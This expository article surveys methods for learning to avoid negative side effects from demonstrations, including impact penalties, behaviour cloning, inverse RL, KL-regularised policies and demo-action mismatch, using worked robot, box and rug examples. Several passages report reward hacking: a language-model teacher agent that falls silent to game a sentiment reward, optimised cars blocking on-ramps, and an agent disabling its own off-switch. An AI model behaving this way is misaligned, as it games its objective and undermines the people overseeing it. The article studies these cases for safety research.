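# Learning to avoid negative side effects from demonstrations

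## What a negative side effect is and what a demonstration can reveal

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's action that the agent's model and objective leave out. The agent, which may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, picks actions that score well on a human-written objective that is incomplete. In the best-known example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

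Watching a person do a task can reveal what the objective leaves out. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of states and actions in which a person, or some other expert, does the task acceptably. Sometimes the demonstrator makes an effort that the task itself does not require, and an agent can treat that effort as evidence about what to avoid.

### A robot, a box and a rug

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything the model records about one moment. For a robot that must push a box across a room, the state is the robot's position on a grid, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of surface is under it. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one cell to the left. The *transition function* $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends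 only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. The *reward function* $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. This robot's reward is −1 for every move and depends on nothing else. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

A rug lies in the middle of the room. The straight route over it takes 10 moves and the route around it takes 14, so the total rewards are −10 and −14, and the optimal policy pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug. Because this policy is optimal for the reward the robot was given, a better planner or longer training would only make the robot more likely to take this route. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, define the side effects they study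 as those that would remain even if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the given reward. Accidents that happen while an agent is still learning belong to a separate subject called safe exploration.

### Definitions and assumptions

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines its terms using a similar example of a box and a rug. The *primary policy* is optimal for the assigned task alone, and the agent computes it before it has any information about side effects. The function $N(\zeta, E)$ gives the probability that a side effect occurs during a trajectory $\zeta$ in an environment $E$. The agent initially has no access to this function.

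The severity of a side effect depends on the user as well as on the damage. One household may not mind a mark on a rug that another would pay to have cleaned, so the penalty in the definition includes a parameter for the user's tolerance. Severity can range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. The box-pushing experiments assign a penalty of 5 for pushing the box across one kind of surface and 10 for another. The agent learns a *penalty function*, which estimates how bad the side effect of each action is in each state.

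A side effect is *avoidable* in an environment if some policy completes the task and has $N = 0$ on every trajectory it can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable. Dirtying the rug is avoidable because the robot can take the clean 14-move route. If the rug covered the whole floor, the effect would be unavoidable and the robot could at best limit it. The definition doesn't consider how much task reward the clean route loses. If that route took 100 moves, the effect would still be avoidable, though many users would rather have the dirt. The slack is a separate quantity that measures how much task reward a user will give up.

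Saisubramanian and colleagues then narrow the problem by assuming that the effect is immediate, so that it appears as soon as the action is over and belongs to one state and one action. This excludes a case that Lindner and colleagues discuss, in which an agent goes shopping, leaves the front door open, and the wind later knocks over a vase. They also assume that the effect is deterministic, so pushing the box over the rug dirties it every time. However, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) say in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that methods for deterministic effects often extend to probabilistic ones with little or no change.

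The effect must also be undesirable but not catastrophic, and it must not stop the agent from finishing the task. This assumption justifies putting the task ahead of avoiding the side effect, which would be unacceptable if the side effect were an injury. For safety-critical failures, the same group's 2020 survey recommends redesigning the model and testing it thoroughly before it goes back into service. Finally, the method assumes that the agent's model contains everything the task requires. The robot already has what it needs to push a box, so it can learn the penalty as a separate function without changing its task reward.

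### Why a designer cannot write the list in advance

A designer who thinks of the rug can add a penalty for it in one line. But a room also has sockets to short and walls to scratch, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a specification has to cover what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". Both papers connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action should leave unchanged. Lindner and colleagues split the reward into a task part and an environment part. The designer is building the robot for the task, so what belongs in the task part comes to mind fairly easily, but the environment part has to cover anything else that could happen.

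More careful design can prevent only some negative side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are hard to foresee, that people use systems in different places from those where developers test them, and that users differ from one another. They give real examples. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. In this last case, the instruction reflected what everyone wanted, but the cars lacked the information that a gull will leave if a car edges towards it.

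### What a detour is evidence of

A person who cares about the rug goes round it without being asked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why this is informative. On their account a demonstration is an implicit choice. The demonstrator picks one path out of all the paths open to her, and the ones she passes over are part of the evidence. They model her as approximately rational, so that the probability of a path $\xi$ rises exponentially with its reward $r(\xi)$:

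$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better path. At zero she chooses at random.

Suppose the rug example has only the two routes, and the person's real reward is −1 per move and $-w$ for a dirty rug. The formula then gives the route around a probability of $1/(1 + e^{\beta(4-w)})$. With $\beta = 1$, someone who does not mind the dirt ($w = 0$) would go around less than 2 per cent of the time, and someone for whom the dirt is as bad as 10 moves would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. An agent that initially considers these two people equally likely and sees one detour should assign a probability of about 98 per cent to the second. If the person always picks the better route, one detour shows that $w \geq 4$, meaning that a dirty rug is at least as bad as four extra moves, but it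 does not show how much worse.

The inference also depends on which paths the agent assumes were available to the demonstrator. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky because nobody observes it. If the box sticks on the rug's fringe and no one can push it across, the 10-move route was never available, and the agent can learn nothing about dirt from the detour.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea by doing without the recording. Their algorithm receives a single state, a room as a person called Alice left it, and infers which preferences would have led to that state. If Alice has been walking through the room and a vase in the middle is intact, that suggests she took care not to break it. In their tests, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative reward. It also gave carpets a small positive reward, but only because the paths to Alice's likely destination usually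 crossed them, so the estimate reflects habits and the room's layout as well as real preferences.

Another of their rooms shows a limit of such evidence. The vase stands directly on the robot's route but far from any sensible route for Alice, so the algorithm assigns it a weight close to zero and the robot breaks it. Demonstrations have the same limit, because a demonstrator's path is evidence about the rug only if the rug was in the way.

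### Penalties that need no demonstrations

In that room, two methods that make no use of human behaviour kept the vase whole. One of them was *relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which belongs to a family of penalties on change in general. The case for such penalties, as Amodei and colleagues make it, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to harm than to help. Relative reachability compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, for instance the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, and averages the loss of access over all states $s$:

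$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $\text{reach}(x, y)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation*, which considers the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent is penalized by $\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of kind $i$ it can expect after action $a$ and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its own off-switch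 without penalty, since staying on increases the reward it can attain.

If the robot's state records whether a rug is dirty, either penalty, given enough weight, should make the robot go around a rug it cannot clean. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took the approach beyond toy grids and tested it in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. On the task where new cells appear at random, their agent caused 39 per cent of the side effects that an agent without the penalty did, and earned 11 per cent more reward. In a separate test on an easier task, the agent stopped moving when they set the weight too high. Choosing the weight is still difficult, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it during operation to bound the long-run rate of bad outcomes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026),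 a study of agents that use software tools, still cites the penalty on unreachable states as reinforcement learning's version of side-effect avoidance.

These methods can also penalise changes people want. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops after ten time steps unless someone gives it a fresh battery. Alice wants the train to run, but the robot's reward covers only reaching a door. Relative reachability treats using up a battery as damage, so the robot lets the train stop. The algorithm that infers preferences had one missing battery and a running train as evidence, and its robot delivered the next battery. The test did not include attainable utility preservation, but the same objection applies to it, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable change even more. Lindner and colleagues conclude that somebody must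 still specify which impacts are good or bad.

Demonstrations are one source for that judgement. Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty to be more robust than learning from people, because what an agent learns from people depends on how varied the teaching situations are. The far-away vase example supports them on that point, while the battery example shows what is lost by using a penalty instead. They suggest combining the two approaches.

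### The order of the work

Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent collect data about side effects, learn a penalty that generalises from the data, and replan. One way they collect data is demo-action mismatch, which marks the agent's action as suspect wherever it differs from the demonstrated action in the same state. Relying on the result takes more steps than these. The first is to choose a method, and above all to decide whether the robot should copy the person or learn only what to avoid. The agent then compares the demonstrated routes with its own and derives a penalty or a constraint from the differences. Next, somebody has to check coverage, the part of the state space for which the demonstrations supply data. If every recorded push went north of the rug, the data contain nothing about the lamp to the south, and the agent needs to ask a person about it. The agent uses the answers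 to plan its own route under the penalty, and this route may differ from the person's. The last step is to run the new policy and count the dirty rugs, including in rooms that no demonstrator has entered.

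## Choosing between copying the demonstrator and learning only what to avoid

Given a recording of someone pushing a box around a rug, a robot can copy her, pursue its own task while staying close to what she does, or pursue its own task and learn from her only what to avoid. The choice matters most when the demonstrator is careful but inefficient. Suppose she steers two cells wider of the rug than she has to. Her route takes 18 moves, 4 more than the 14 needed to avoid the rug. Going over the rug takes 10. The table has four rows because copying has two common forms.

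| Use of the recordings | What the robot needs besides them | What it learns | Its route in the same room | What it does in a new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her actions | Nothing | Her action in each recorded state | 18 moves, clean | Guesses, unless the new states resemble recorded ones |
| Infer her whole reward | A way to plan, and an assumption about how rational she is | One reward covering task and side effects | 14 or 18 moves, clean | Plans a new route, but may avoid harmless floor near every rug |
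| Pursue the task but stay close to her | A task reward and an estimate of her policy | A policy that balances the two | 18 moves, or fewer if her recordings contain shorter stretches | Relies on a guess about what she would do there |
| Keep the task reward and learn a penalty | A task reward, a way to plan, and a slack of at least 4 moves | A penalty function | 14 moves, clean, if the penalty falls only on the rug | Goes around rugs, but ignores hazards that no recording revealed |

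### Copying her actions

*Behaviour cloning* turns demonstrations into ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write its simplest version as a search through a class of policies $\Pi$ for the one that disagrees least often with the recordings:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}$$

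There are $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each, and $x_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and action at step $h$ of recording $i$. The robot needs no reward function, which is useful for tasks such as grasping, where a good grasp is easier to demonstrate than to define.

Copying also gives the robot no reason to skip wasted moves. If it dropped the 4 extra moves, it would disagree with the recording and score worse. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, note that in the usual formulation of imitation learning, the best possible policy is the expert's own. To do better, they add a second objective, a curiosity bonus for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. Their agents outperformed the expert on Atari games and simulated walking tasks. However, they concede that such a bonus may lead an agent to pursue something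 the demonstrations do not imply. In the room with the rug, it might well lead the robot onto the rug, the one surface the demonstrator never crossed.

Cloning has a second weakness, which researchers call *compounding errors*. The robot learns from states that the demonstrator visited, but a mistake may take it to a state she never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a cloned policy goes wrong once in a thousand moves and never recovers. On average it loses about 0.17 moves of an 18-move task and about 15 moves of a 180-move task, so it loses about ninety times as many moves when the task is ten times as long. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in general, if the error rate per step is $\epsilon$, the loss over $H$ steps is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$, as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) recounts.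 *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same argument to software agents that learn to use websites by imitating a teacher.

Researchers still disagree about how much this quadratic growth matters in practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues then showed that cloning can avoid it if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step and training minimises the logarithmic loss. Under these assumptions, the bound grows only linearly with the length of the task, and it does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between the clone and the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), by contrast, reports that cloning got markedly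 worse with length on simulated control tasks, and suggests that the main cause is misspecification, meaning that no policy available to the learner matches the expert's. A robot whose state leaves out the type of surface would have this problem, because it can't see the rug that makes the demonstrator turn.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when robots choose continuous quantities, such as forces, errors can grow exponentially even if the physical system is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage prevents this. A common remedy is to have the policy commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that committing to $k$ actions at a time can reduce the error growth over $H$ steps from $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 16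 steps and chunks of 4, that is a reduction from 65,536 to 625. The paper also proves that a policy that merely acts on older observations gets the same reduction.

Another remedy is to collect better data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot runs its learned policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the robot reached, and the robot retrains on the enlarged data. This would teach the robot what to do if it slid onto the rug, but it needs an expert who is available throughout training. Without one, the robot learns the demonstrator's care only for the situations in her recordings.

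### Inferring her whole reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and the robot then plans with that reward. In the version that Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the inferred reward $\hat r$ must make the expert's policy $\pi_E$ at least as good as any other policy $\pi$:

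$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Many different rewards make the demonstrator's behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then equally good. So does a reward given only for following her exact path, and doubling any reward that fits produces another that fits. An algorithm needs a further rule to choose among them, and the choice matters because rewards that make the same behavior optimal in the recorded room can lead to different behavior in the next one.

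The 18-move demonstrator makes the choice harder. If the algorithm assumes she is perfectly rational and applies a penalty of 1 per move, a penalty on the rug cannot explain her route, since the 14-move route avoids the rug too. The algorithm has to add a penalty for pushing a box close to the rug, large enough to outweigh the 4 extra moves. A robot with this reward also takes 18 moves, and it keeps boxes just as far from every other rug. If the algorithm allows for mistakes, it can treat the extra moves as one, and the robot takes 14. But under the previous section's model of approximate rationality, with $\beta = 1$, the 18-move route is only about one fifty-fifth as likely as the 14-move one. The algorithm needs more recordings, or an assumption about her, to decide whether she made an unlikely mistake or had a hidden preference.

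Inverse reinforcement learning can outperform the demonstrator, but only if it correctly infers which parts of her behaviour were mistakes. Zhao and colleagues say this is difficult with very few demonstrations, because the method searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

### Pursuing the task while staying close to her

A robot that already has a task reward can pursue it and pay a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the choices that $\pi$ makes. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $R(y)$ the reward for choice $y$, the best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

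$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\lambda\big)$$

The reward multiplies the demonstrator's probabilities, so a route she never takes keeps a probability of zero. If she always takes the 18-move route, so does the robot, whatever the weight. If she takes the 14-move route one time in ten, the robot can take it more often, and with $\lambda = 1$ it takes it 86 per cent of the time.

The formula amplifies her lapses in the same way. Suppose that in a hundred runs she takes the 18-move route 89 times, takes the 14-move route 10 times, and cuts across the rug once. The task reward favours the rug, so with $\lambda = 1$ the robot crosses it in 82 per cent of its runs. Raising $\lambda$ to 4 reduces this to 6 per cent, but the robot then takes her 18-move route 72 per cent of the time. Because the penalty does not separate her wasteful habits from her careful ones, the single weight $\lambda$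 controls how much of both the robot keeps.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why staying close can work at all. They assume that the designer's reward $\tilde R$ is a proxy: it correlates with the true reward $R$ in the situations that a base policy produces, and may fail elsewhere. Counting moves is a good proxy on the floor where the demonstrator walks and a bad one on the rug. They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. If the correlation is $r$, and the policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

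$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected discounted reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is a divergence that rises steeply when a policy visits states the base policy rarely reaches. The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can measure directly. The robot can optimise the right side, which is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy.

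Comparing visits can catch harm that comparing actions misses. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy took similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. With the best penalty weight that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, penalising differences in actions gave about −73 thousand, while penalising differences in visits gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. A designer without the true reward would find that weight harder to identify.

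Their result also shows how such a robot can do better than its demonstrator. It may combine parts of different recordings, so if she wastes moves at the start of one run and at the end of another, the robot can join the efficient parts of the two runs. It can't take a 14-move route along cells she never entered, even though the floor there is bare.

The robot seldom has the demonstrator's actual policy, only an imitation learned from recordings. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that relying on an imitation can remove most of the protection. A careful imitator is uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A reward-seeking agent can then make those actions more likely. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a thousand to the woman pushing the box over the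 rug. If the robot always pushes it over the rug, its KL divergence from the imitator is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Its divergence from the woman's actual policy is infinite, because she would never do this.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised Bayesian imitator. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that scores almost as high as possible on the flawed reward and diverges little from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which it does extremely slowly.

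Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a total budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Falling silent used some of the budget, but staying silent used very little more. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. Ten nats are enough to make an agent certain to do something that the base model would do with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. The experiment used only a handful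 of training runs and one model that is fairly weak by current standards, and they say that it supports parts of their argument without confirming the theorem.

One proposed fix is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the demonstrator, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. With high probability, this imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

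### Keeping the task reward and learning a penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues instead use the demonstrations only as evidence about side effects, and say their agent "does not mimic human behavior". The learned penalty becomes a second objective alongside the task reward, and the agent reduces the penalty as far as the slack allows.

Researchers give two reasons for keeping the reward for the task separate from the reward for avoiding side effects. First, a user can more easily see and control how much task performance the agent gives up to avoid side effects, especially when the two are measured in different units, such as minutes and cleaning bills. Second, new data about side effects, such as those involving rugs, cannot damage the part of the model already trained for the task, such as pushing a box. If developers instead replaced the whole reward of a system in use, they would have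 to evaluate the system extensively again, in case the new reward introduced new risks.

In the example, the robot counts its own moves and needs the demonstrator only to learn that the rug is off limits. With a slack of 4 or more, it takes the 14-move route and doesn't copy her wasted moves. It can therefore do better than she did without guessing which of her moves were mistakes, provided it learns to penalize only the rug. But because it compares actions state by state, her detour may lead it to penalize bare floor too. The robot also can't always fall back on her route, which is 8 moves longer than the primary policy's and so isn't allowed with a slack of 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that their agent did worse when the demonstrated actions exceeded the slack. In their experiments with avoidable side effects, learning from demonstrations did better than learning nothing, but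 more demonstrations did not always reduce the damage.

The method also fails differently from cloning. In the box-pushing tests, the penalty depends on whether the robot is pushing the box and on the type of surface, so it carries over to a rug in another room. If that room also contains a floor lamp, and no recording showed one, the penalty does not cover it. A cloned robot in an unfamiliar room may wander off or stop, whereas a robot using the penalty will take the shortest route to its goal, even if it hits the lamp.

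### When copying is the better choice

The argument for a separate penalty assumes that the task reward is correct, even if incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator where the task reward was wrong. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, which goes with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 thousand under the base policy, which was modelled on human driving, to −57.38 thousand. A penalty for splashing pedestrians would not have helped, because the task itself was defined wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues write that in such a case the designer may do better to use the base policy unchanged. The best policies that stayed close to the base policy did better still, at −1.15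 thousand, so copying is the fallback for a designer who cannot reliably keep the optimised policy close to it.

One way to choose is to watch the primary policy before using any demonstrations. If it delivers the box but dirties the rug, the task reward is probably sound, and a penalty can correct the side effect. If it fails to deliver what the user wanted, the robot should keep to routes it has been shown rather than optimise that reward freely.

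Copying also has an advantage when harm comes late or depends on a sequence of actions. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues excludes such cases, but a robot that copies a careful shopper's whole routine will close the front door behind it, even without any information about the wind and the vase. This advantage may outweigh 4 wasted moves if the routine is short, the room hardly changes, and there are plenty of recordings.

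### Learning from demonstrations of what not to do

Recordings of bad behaviour can serve as warnings. Venuto and colleagues call this avoidance learning. Their agent sees the states that a dangerous demonstrator visits, without the actions, and earns its task reward plus a bonus for visiting different states:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat d_\pi \,\|\, \hat d_e)\Big]$$

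Here $\hat d_\pi$ and $\hat d_e$ estimate how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each state, and $\beta$ now sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is the earlier divergence penalty with its sign reversed.

They tested the bonus in grid worlds with lava, using demonstrators they had trained to walk into the lava. An agent with the bonus learned to stay one cell further from the lava than an agent without it. It usually learned faster too, though the gain varied widely. On one grid it needed 304,000 frames to reach 85 per cent success, against 972,000 without the bonus, and on another it needed 842,000 against 891,000. The improvement was larger in three-dimensional worlds seen through a camera, where they used a related bonus for unfamiliar images, but they warn that this improvement depended on the random seeds.

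A bad demonstration shows the harm itself, which a careful expert's demonstration never does. But most of what a bad demonstrator does is harmless. Someone who pushes the box over the rug still starts and finishes in the right places, and the bonus discourages the robot from entering those cells as much as from crossing the rug. Venuto and colleagues had to tune the weight so that the agent would still follow the demonstrator along the shared part of their routes. They also had to know in advance that lava was dangerous, since they trained a demonstrator to seek it out. For a side effect that nobody foresaw, the bad demonstration would have to be a recording of an accident that had already happened.

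## Comparing the demonstrated action with the agent's own, state by state

Demo-action mismatch turns recordings of careful people into penalties for a robot that keeps its task reward and learns only a penalty. The method compares the robot's own action with the person's in each recorded state and treats the robot's action as suspect wherever the two differ.

### From blind spots to side effects

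Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the rule for a different purpose. They studied agents that learn in a simulator and then work in the real world, looking for *blind spots*, states in which the policy makes serious errors because the simulator and the world differ. Their example is a driving simulator that contains no ambulances. A car trained in it keeps driving when an ambulance approaches, because it cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car. The two call for different actions, so more training in the simulator would not help. The researchers therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a separate classifier to predict where it was likely to fail, so that the car could ask for help there.

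The classifier needs examples of failure. A person can supply them by watching the agent and stopping it whenever it goes wrong, but this takes constant attention. Doing the task while the agent observes is usually easier. But a demonstration shows only what the person did, so the agent has to guess whether its own action would have been bad. Ramakrishnan and colleagues based this guess on the difference between the two actions.

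Ece Kamar, one of the researchers on that project, then helped to adapt the rule to side effects. It appears in an extended abstract by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, and the same three published a fuller account in 2022. A person records a limited number of complete runs, from start to goal. For each recorded state $s$, in which the person took action $a_D$, the agent looks up the action $\pi(s)$ of its primary policy and labels that action:

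$$R_N(s, \pi(s)) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq a_D \\ 0 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a_D \end{cases}$$

Saisubramanian and colleagues set $k$ to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in the box-pushing domain. The agent then fits a random forest to the labels. This model averages many decision trees and lets the agent predict penalties for states that nobody visited.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a variant in which the robot chooses the states and the person demonstrates one safe action in each, instead of a whole run. The comparison is the same, and every mismatch is labeled as a severe side effect.

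False alarms have different effects in the two uses. A false blind spot leads an agent to ask an unnecessary question, while a false penalty leads a planner to change its route.

### Fourteen steps around the rug

Suppose the box starts at column 0, row 0, and the goal is at column 9, row 1. The rug covers columns 3 to 5 and rows −2 to 2. The direct route takes nine moves east and one north, and crosses the rug. The shortest route that avoids the rug passes north of it and takes 14 moves. When several moves are equally good for the task, the planner goes east if east lies on a shortest route. Its primary policy therefore goes east in every state on the person's route.

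| Steps | Cells (column, row) | Person's move | Agent's move | Label | Effect of the agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (0,0), (1,0) | East | East | 0 | Harmless |
| 3–5 | (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | North | East | $k$ | Pushes the box onto the rug |
| 6–9 | (2,3) to (5,3) | East | East | 0 | Harmless |
| 10–11 | (6,3), (6,2) | South | East | $k$ | Harmless, and just as good as the person's move |
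| 12–14 | (6,1), (7,1), (8,1) | East | East | 0 | Harmless |

The comparison gives 9 matches and 5 mismatches. Three of the mismatches (60 per cent) are true alarms. The other two occur because the person turned south as soon as she had passed the rug, while the agent would have turned later.

This share depends on how the planner breaks ties. If the planner breaks them by moving to the goal's row first, its primary policy is equally good, but the same recording and rug then produce 8 mismatches, of which 4 are true alarms.

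One could try to remove the false alarms by ignoring any mismatch in which the person's move was also optimal for the task. With the planner in the table, this removes both false alarms, but it also removes the true alarm at (2,0), where the person's move north took the box into the goal's row and so lay on a shortest route. The two other true alarms remain. With the other planner, the filter leaves 2 of the 8 mismatches, and only one is a true alarm. It discards three true alarms along the north edge of the rug because the person's move east lay on a route as short as the agent's route south onto the rug.

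### What false alarms do to the plan

If the robot stores its penalties cell by cell, the two false alarms don't affect its performance on this task, because the person's own route avoids them, but they can affect it on the next one. Suppose the robot has to push a box along row 3 from column 2 to column 9, which takes seven moves over bare floor. The penalty of 10 for going east from (6,3) lies on this route, so a robot with a slack of 2 will take nine moves to avoid floor that can't be damaged.

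Storing penalties cell by cell also fails to protect the rug. On the original task, the robot can avoid all five marked actions by going one row south and crossing the rug there, which takes 12 moves. The robot therefore fits a model to the labels so that the penalty applies to rugs in general.

Suppose the model's only input is the surface onto which the action would push the box. The recording contains three pushes onto the rug, all labelled 10, and eleven onto bare floor, of which two are labelled 10 and nine are labelled 0. A model that predicts averages will predict a penalty of 10 for a push onto a rug and about 1.8 for a push onto bare floor. In this room the robot still goes around, because the predicted penalty is 25 for the clean route and 43 for the direct one.

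However, every move over bare floor now counts as slight damage, so long detours get large penalties. In another room, the direct route again has 10 moves, but only one is onto a rug, and the shortest detour adds 6 moves. The predicted penalty is about 26 for crossing the rug and 29 for going around it, so the robot crosses, even if the user allows a slack of 6. With correct labels, the penalties would have been 10 and 0, and the robot would have taken the detour given that slack.

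### Two kinds of noise

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the false alarms in this example *action-mismatch noise*. They arise because two different actions can both be acceptable in the same state. This noise makes safe states look unsafe, so an agent that treats every mismatch as a sign of danger becomes too cautious.

*State-representation noise* arises when the agent cannot tell apart states that differ in the real world. Suppose the household keeps the rug rolled up on eight days out of ten, and the robot's state records only its position. On those eight days the person pushes the box east, as the robot would, and the label is 0. On the other two days she turns north, and the label is $k$. The robot receives all ten labels for the same recorded state. Because most of them are 0, a state where going east is bad looks safe.

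By the 2018 definition, an agent's state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states it represents, so this state is one. If state-representation noise were the only noise, a single unacceptable label would therefore prove a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels could rule one out. If the rug is out two days in ten, ten visits on randomly chosen days still have an 11 per cent chance of all missing it. With action-mismatch noise, even an unacceptable label is not proof, because it may come from a harmless difference between the two actions.

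Averaging the labels does not separate the two problems. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty where one state of the model covers several real ones. For the rolled-up rug, the expected penalty is 2 out of 10. The false alarms in the previous example gave bare floor a penalty of 1.8, so the robot would treat floor that is always harmless almost the same as floor that sometimes has a rug on it.

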